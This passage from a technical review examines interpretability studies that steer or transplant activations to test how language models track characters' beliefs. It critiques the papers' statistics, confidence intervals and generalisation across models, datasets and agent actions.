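*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) gives a likely reason for the advantage. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, adjusting the strength so that every direction disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the average difference than the best directions for probing were.

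Suppose two classes differ by 2 in each of two entries, and the variance within each class is 1 for the first entry and 4 for the second. If the entries vary independently, the best linear probe divides each difference by that entry's variance, giving weights of 2 and 0.5, so it relies mainly on the less noisy first entry. If the model's answer depends mainly on the second entry, pushing along the probe's direction will have little effect, while pushing along the average difference, (2, 2), changes both entries equally. However, Sadeghi and Becker didn't test characters' beliefs, and Bortoletto and colleagues' two methods also edit different parts of the model.

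The 91% joint accuracy of Llama-2-13B-chat is far better evidence than DeepSeek's false-belief score, since answering "oat milk" every time would give a joint accuracy of zero. But a model's true-belief, false-belief and joint scores needn't come from the same edit, because Bortoletto and colleagues chose the strength and layer separately for each score. Llama-2-13B's three scores can't all come from the same edit. A model that is right on 85% of the true-belief versions and 88% of the false-belief versions must get both right in at least 85 + 88 − 100 = 73% of scenarios, but the reported joint accuracy is 66%.

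The smallest gains may not involve beliefs. Before steering, Llama-2-7B and three of the Pythia models scored exactly 44% on true beliefs, false beliefs and both together, for all three question types. The simplest explanation is that they always chose the same option letter, and that the right answer had the same letter in both versions of a scenario. If so, where probe steering raised the score only to 54%, as it did in several cases, the models may have done little more than switch to the other letter.

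A vector from the belief questions also raised Llama-2-13B-chat's joint accuracy from 31% to 87% on questions that ask what a character believes given what they did next. Scored separately, the two parts reached 97% and 94%, well above the human scores, even though these stories leave it unclear what the character noticed. The model may have done so much better by following regularities in how GPT-4 wrote the scenarios.

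To check for side effects, Bortoletto and colleagues replaced the event that changes the object with an irrelevant one, such as a musician starting to play. They report that steering helped here too. But in all 12 models, the scores before and after steering are identical to those for ordinary true-belief stories, so they may be the same results printed twice.

### Models that report too many false beliefs

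Mistral's typical error was to report what was really in the pitcher. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite error in models that process video and text. Their dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 short videos of a grid with three rooms, and each video comes with a written description. In one scenario, a yellow triangle watches a white one enter the red room, then goes into the green room and either closes the door or leaves it open. The white triangle then moves to the purple room, and the model has to say where the yellow triangle believes the white one is.

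GPT-4o was right in every false-belief case but in only 6.2% of the true-belief cases. It nearly always answered as if the door were closed. Its false-belief score alone would have suggested that it understood the task perfectly.

Li and colleagues steered two smaller models with the same head-by-head method. In LLaVA-Next-Video, joint accuracy rose from 0.8% to 22.0%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing each answer independently. In Qwen2-VL, true-belief accuracy rose from 26.6% to 60.4%, and false-belief accuracy stayed at about 97%. With those two scores, joint accuracy should be at least 57.8%, but the reported figure is 31.2%, so the three scores can't all come from one edited model tested on the same pairs of stories.

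The training examples also make the direction hard to interpret. For the false-belief cases, the correct examples include a video of only what the yellow triangle could see, and the incorrect ones include a video of everything. A probe could tell these apart by detecting which kind of video the model received, without any information about the yellow triangle's belief.

### Gains on false beliefs alone

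Chulo and Joshi (2025) applied contrastive activation addition to Gemma-3-4B in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, which is included in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). Steering raised the model's accuracy on 1,000 BigToM false-belief stories from 32.5% to 46.7%. Chulo and Joshi didn't test the steered model on true beliefs, so the result could have the same explanation as DeepSeek's.

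The steered model also did worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Steering corrected 217 answers, or 32% of those that had been wrong. The net gain was 142, so it must have made about 75 answers wrong, or 23% of those that had been right. If steering had only made some answers random, it would have changed equal shares of the right and wrong answers and still raised accuracy towards 50%. Steering favoured the right answer, but not by much. The paper doesn't describe keeping the test stories separate from the 752 examples used to compute the vector, and both come from BigToM's 200 scenarios.

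To explain the gain, Chulo and Joshi trained probes for 45 mental activities on short texts that Gemma had written. After steering, the probes detected activities such as perceiving emotion in more layers, and analytical activities such as questioning in fewer. They conclude that emotional understanding produces the improvement, but the change in what the probes detected could be a side effect. To test their conclusion, they would have to block the emotion-related activity during steering and see whether the gain disappears.

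*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* describes a vector that raises accuracy on false-belief questions. The researchers built it without reference to who is right, by subtracting OLMo 2's activity on questions like "John goes to get the book from the" from its activity on questions like "John thinks the book is in the". They computed the vector for each scenario from the other 11 scenarios, so it couldn't contain that scenario's answer.

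Adding this vector to questions without "thinks" improved the model's answers about false beliefs and worsened its answers about true beliefs. Subtracting it from questions with "thinks" had the reverse effect. The vector seems to strengthen an association between "thinks" and the object's old place, and the same association appeared in OLMo 2's errors during training. A researcher who tested only false beliefs could easily mistake the vector for a direction that helps the model track what John knows.

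### What steering leaves for a donor to test

Because steering copies nothing from another story, Mistral must get the words "oat milk" from the story it is reading or from the answer options. Steering could be acting on something like the router that Steele and colleagues describe, without changing the shared value slot. A transplant can test the content of a belief directly, because donor stories in which the character believes in different colours should lead to different answers in the same original story.

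Steering and transplants are also scored differently. Steering succeeds when the model gives more right answers, which many kinds of bias can cause if the model starts out biased the other way. A transplant succeeds only if the model gives the answer the researcher predicted for that pair of stories. The predicted answer may be wrong, like "beer" in the experiments by Prakash and colleagues, in which case a general improvement in the model couldn't have produced it.

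Steering may also change the model's answers about characters it wasn't meant to affect. Suppose Noor misses the swap and her colleague Ben sees it. Steering strong enough to correct the answer about Noor might also make the model say that Ben believes the pitcher contains oat milk. Transplanting only the information about what Noor saw should not change the answer about Ben. BigToM's questions cover only one character per story, so they can't reveal this error.

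The two methods can be combined. Instead of choosing a strength, a researcher can take the amount of the probe's direction from a donor run:

z_new = z_original + θ(θ·z_donor − θ·z_original)

This is the subspace swap with a single direction, applied to an attention head's output. If the direction encodes whether Noor saw the milk being swapped, a donor story in which she saw it should change the answer from "oat milk" to "almond milk", and one in which she didn't should change it from "almond milk" to "oat milk". If the model's answers change only when the activation is pushed 15 standard deviations along the direction, the direction can influence the model, but its value in ordinary stories probably doesn't determine the answer.

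## How far a transplant carries over to other stories, models and questions

In each lookback experiment, Prakash and colleagues tested the edit on 80 pairs of stories that the model had answered correctly without it. The swap that carries over the donor's finished answer worked in all 80. That is enough to estimate fairly precisely how often the swap would work on new pairs of the same kind, but not how often it would work with other kinds of story, other models or other questions.

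### What 80 successes show

The usual error bar for a success rate s over N pairs comes from the standard error,

√(s(1 − s) ÷ N).

If every pair succeeds, s is 1 and the standard error is 0, as if a failure were impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against this formula for samples smaller than a few hundred. In its simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

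For a perfect score, an exact lower bound is easy to work out. If the edit's true success rate is p, the chance of 80 successes in a row is p⁸⁰. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

p = 0.025^(1/80) ≈ 0.955.

An edit that fails on one pair in 22 could therefore plausibly have scored 80 out of 80. For scores below 100%, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, because the exact interval tends to be too wide.

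| Successes in 80 pairs | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100% to 100% | 95.4% to 100% |
| 76 | 90.2% to 99.8% | 87.8% to 98.0% |
| 60 | 65.5% to 84.5% | 64.5% to 83.2% |

The same caution applies to a count of zero. When Steele and colleagues copied a router into 90 test stories, the model never answered with the donor's colour, but the true rate could still be as high as 4%.

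These intervals apply only to stories like the ones in the sample. Prakash and colleagues drew the names, objects and drinks at random, so the 95.5% lower bound covers new combinations of the same words in the same sentences. All their two-character stories without visibility statements share one template. If the edit depends on something in that template, testing more pairs built from it won't reveal the dependence. Even if the 80 pairs came from four templates, and the edit either always worked or never worked on each template, 80 successes would count as only four independent ones, and the lower bound would fall to 0.025^(1/4), or about 40%.

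The intervals also leave out the stories the model got wrong. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct answers 88.3% of stories without visibility statements correctly. If an edit scored 80 out of 80 on stories the model answers correctly and never worked on the rest, its true success rate over all stories could be as low as 0.883 × 0.955, or about 84%.

### Other models and more characters

Prakash and colleagues repeated their CausalToM experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, again with 80 pairs each, and concluded that both models use the same lookbacks as Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Because of limited computing power, they swapped only whole vectors in these two models and didn't search for subspaces. The replications therefore support their claims about the order in which information reaches each token, but not the claim that an ordering ID occupies a small, separate part of the vector.

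The layer numbers don't carry over either. Llama-3-70B-Instruct fetches the answer word between layers 52 and 56, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has only 48 layers, so a researcher has to search for the right layers in each new model. The team chose the three models for their accuracy, and they come from only two families, so they aren't a random sample.

The team also tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks. They left out visibility statements, which no model had handled consistently with three characters, and found the same binding and answer lookbacks. The third drink makes this result more informative than the original result, because an edit that only steered the model away from the right answer could lead it to either of two wrong drinks.

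Much longer lists need a different kind of prediction. For their lists of 20 groups, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each item i a score based on all three kinds of pointer:

score(i) = w₁ × N(i; p, σ) + w₂ × 1(i = n) + w₃ × 1(i = d)

Here p, n and d are the list positions that the order-based, name-based and direct pointers lead to. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is greatest for positions in the middle of the list. The expression 1(i = n) equals 1 for the item at n and 0 for all others. The researchers fitted the weights to the results of swaps in a small Gemma model.

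This combined program reached 95% agreement with the model's own probabilities. On the same measure, a rule that always picked the item at exactly p reached only 44%, which is worse than the 50% from treating all 20 items as equally likely. That rule predicts "beer" well in a story with two drinks, but it would be a poor predictor in a list this long.

Distance in the text matters too. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups, the order-based pointer became less precise. With about 10,000 tokens of filler in total, it carried almost no usable information about the groups in the first half of the list, except the first. Few of the belief stories in these experiments are longer than a paragraph.

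The pointer also depends on which item the question asks for. CausalToM questions ask for the drink, which comes last in its group. If the question were "Who filled the cup with coffee?", the answer would be a name that comes before the drink. The vector at "Carla" therefore can't contain "coffee", which a name-based pointer would need to match. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models relied on direct pointers instead when the answer came first in its group. An edit that works for "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" may therefore fail when the question asks for the character instead.

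### The same steps in different directions

Prakash and colleagues also tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM. They call the results preliminary, because BigToM stories don't allow all the experiments that CausalToM does.

In one test, the researchers replaced a story's question with one from another story, so that it asked about a character who wasn't there, and the model answered "unknown". They then ran the model on the other story, where that character does appear, and copied the vector at the character's name in the question into the first run. At layers 9 to 28, this changed the answer from "unknown" to the state of the object in question. They conclude that the name's vector holds the ID "first character". But BigToM questions concern one main character, so a marker for "the main character" would give the same result.

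The next test used two unrelated stories. The right answer was "thrilling plot" in the donor story, the first of its two states, and "almond milk" in the original, the second of its two. Copying the last token's vector from the donor into the original at layers 33 to 51 made the model answer "oat milk", the first state in the original story. Copying it after layer 59 made the model answer "thrilling plot". The pattern is almost the same as in CausalToM.

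| Vectors swapped | Layers in CausalToM | Layers in BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, giving the original story's other state | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| Last token, giving the donor's answer | after 56 | after 59 |
| Visibility sentence only | 10–23 | up to 17 |
| Later tokens only | after 31 | after 26 |
| Visibility sentence and later tokens | from 10 | all |

"Oat milk" is harder to interpret here than "beer" was in CausalToM. A BigToM story normally mentions the old contents before the new ones, so a character who missed the change believes the first state mentioned, and a character who saw it believes the second. The swap might have moved "the first state mentioned" or "the state before the change", and either would lead to "oat milk". A story that mentioned the almond milk before the oat milk it replaced would distinguish these two explanations.

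For the visibility swaps in the last three rows, Prakash and colleagues paired true-belief stories with false-belief ones and swapped in both directions. The predicted answer was always the other state in the original story, so an edit that only pushed the model towards the pitcher's real contents would fail in one direction. As in CausalToM, there is a range of layers, here about 18 to 26, where the combined swap works but neither partial swap does.

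At the last token, the pointer to the right state has the same role in CausalToM and BigToM but lies in significantly different subspaces. Researchers therefore can't expect directions learned on CausalToM to work on BigToM.

A swap along a direction found in one dataset could lose much of its effect in another. Suppose "first state" and "second state" in BigToM differ by 10 units along a direction v, and the researcher swaps along a direction u from CausalToM, at 60 degrees to v. The swap moves 10 × cos 60° = 5 units along u, which changes the amount along v by 5 × cos 60° = 2.5 units. This is a quarter of the full difference and may be too little to change the answer. If u and v were perpendicular, the swap would have no effect along v.

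The researcher would then have to find the subspace again for each new kind of story. A failed edit with the old directions would show only that the pointer isn't in those directions, and the model could still have it elsewhere. But two subspaces can look quite different and still be partly interchangeable, like those for stated and inferred beliefs. Editing BigToM stories with the CausalToM directions would therefore be a more direct test than comparing the subspaces. Copying a whole vector from a CausalToM run into a BigToM run would also be more direct, and would test whether the later layers can use a pointer from the other kind of story.

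### What one character thinks another believes

A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief. Steele and colleagues tested whether models track such beliefs, using stories in which Ben thinks a cup is blue and Anna knows it is red. The model then had to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". The base version of Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in 9% of cases and the instruction-tuned version in 94%. Base models failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters, giving the cup's real colour.

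Worked examples raised scores to only 11% for the 7-billion-parameter base model and 37% for the 14-billion-parameter one, and the larger model's answers depended on the order of the clauses. But both models scored 100% when the prompt walked them through the reasoning. With a shorter prompt that named only the two steps, Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, the smaller model scored 99% and the larger 100%. Steele and colleagues conclude that the base models are already capable of second-order belief and need only a cue to use that ability.

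That conclusion may be too strong, because Anna is right about what Ben believes. "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is" and "Ben thinks the cup is" have the same answer, so once a prompt draws attention to Ben's belief, the model can repeat the colour and ignore Anna. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) makes a general distinction between the number of beliefs nested in a question and the number the story lets a reader tell apart. In earlier work it cites, some deeply nested questions could be solved by following only part of the chain, and performance dropped sharply when the experimenters blocked that shortcut.

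The same problem affects the transplant results. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace trained on first-order beliefs controlled second-order answers at 0.90 of its own range, and one trained on second-order beliefs controlled first-order answers at 1.00. Steele and colleagues infer that both kinds of belief use the same value slot. But we would expect the same figures if the model treated the question about Anna as a question about Ben.

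Steele and colleagues' test of the router is better designed, since it uses three colours. For example, the cup is red, Ben believes it is blue, and Anna wrongly thinks Ben believes it is green. In the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, given worked examples, the subspace that selects the nested answer had no effect on first-order questions, and the first-order router had no effect on nested questions. The best-aligned directions of the two subspaces are about 70 degrees apart. So this model does distinguish what Ben believes from what Anna thinks he believes. But the evidence for the shared slot and for the separate router comes from different models, and Steele and colleagues haven't replicated either result for beliefs in another model family.

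The models were also tested on a second kind of story, in which one character moves an object while another is away. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 97%, and the order in which the text mentioned the two places made little difference. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had scored 88% on the first kind of story but scored only 57% to 65% on this one, and its accuracy differed by 60 to 70 percentage points between the two orders. A second-order transplant that worked in Llama on stories about cups could easily fail on stories about places, because the donor run would often not contain the right answer.

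### Other wordings

The router results across paraphrases are more encouraging. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the router carried over from "believes" to "reckons" and "is convinced", and it brought in the donor's colour in at most 1.4% of cases. In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues varied the wording more widely, using four phrasings for each of several kinds of context, including beliefs, dreams and films. They report that the signal for the context was still present.

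However, the three verbs are close in meaning and fit the same sentence. "Knows" would be a harder test because it implies that the belief is true, and "doubts" would be harder because it reverses the attitude. Neither verb would test whether the router works when the question mentions no attitude. OLMo 2 often gave different answers when asked where David thinks the wine is and where he goes to get it, so a router for the first wording may have little effect on the second.

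### From answers to actions

When a language model predicts where David will go, it is still answering a question about a story. A model that acts as an agent also has to choose its own next move, and changing what it reports may not change what it does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers.

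The model moves through a nine-by-nine grid, where it has to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it receives the full grid as text, writes its reasoning and chooses one of four directions. The study examines the model's own beliefs about where it is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Nobody else is in the grid, so the results are only indirectly relevant to beliefs about characters.

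The researchers tried to redirect the model by editing either its written reasoning or its internal activity. The text edit added a sentence stating that the model's second-choice move was correct. The other edits changed the model's internal activity at the last 12 tokens of reasoning, or fewer if the reasoning was shorter.

| Edit | Cases in which the model chose the intended move |
|---|---|
| Added sentence, eventual move had a probability below 0.7 | 100% |
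| Added sentence, probability 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| Added sentence, probability 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| Added sentence, probability 0.95 or higher | 62.5% |
| Whole state of the last 12 tokens, from a donor run | 20.8% |
| Steering along a direction associated with the move | 3.6% |
| Steering along a random direction | 3.6% |
| A small subspace, from a donor run | 0% |

Adding a neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the added sentence mattered. Transplanting the donor's whole state changed the move in 25.0% of cases, including those where the model chose a third direction. Both 25.0% and the earlier 20.8% are multiples of 1/24, so they may come from as few as 24 pairs. If so, the Wilson interval for the 20.8% would run from about 9% to 40%.

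The comparison is uneven because the added sentence names the move outright and every layer processes it. The activity edits change at most 12 tokens at the tested layers, out of a median of 1,480 tokens of reasoning, so attention can still retrieve the original plan from the rest of the text. Okcu and colleagues also had no steering direction known to work on this model, so they couldn't confirm that the method itself was effective. They conclude only that these edits don't control the move reliably.

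Other results from the study give a stronger reason to doubt that a changed belief will change an action. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still chose to walk into it. The researchers also recorded 682 changes in the model's preferred move while it reasoned. Only 14 of these coincided with any of its answers about the current state changing from right to wrong or wrong to right. The same could happen with characters' beliefs. After a successful transplant, an assistant might correctly say that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk and still not warn her about the almond milk. To detect this, a researcher would have to score whether the assistant warns her as well as what it answers.

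Models that reason in writing also make these methods harder to apply. Researchers mapped the lookbacks, the value slot and the routers in open models released by the end of 2024, and mostly had them answer immediately. If a newer model first writes "Noor didn't see the swap, so she thinks it's oat milk", it has stated the belief it inferred and can copy the answer from its own sentence. An edit to the story's visibility sentence after that point might not change the answer. The researcher would have to make the transplant before the model starts to reason, let it write freely, and check whether the reasoning changes along with the answer.
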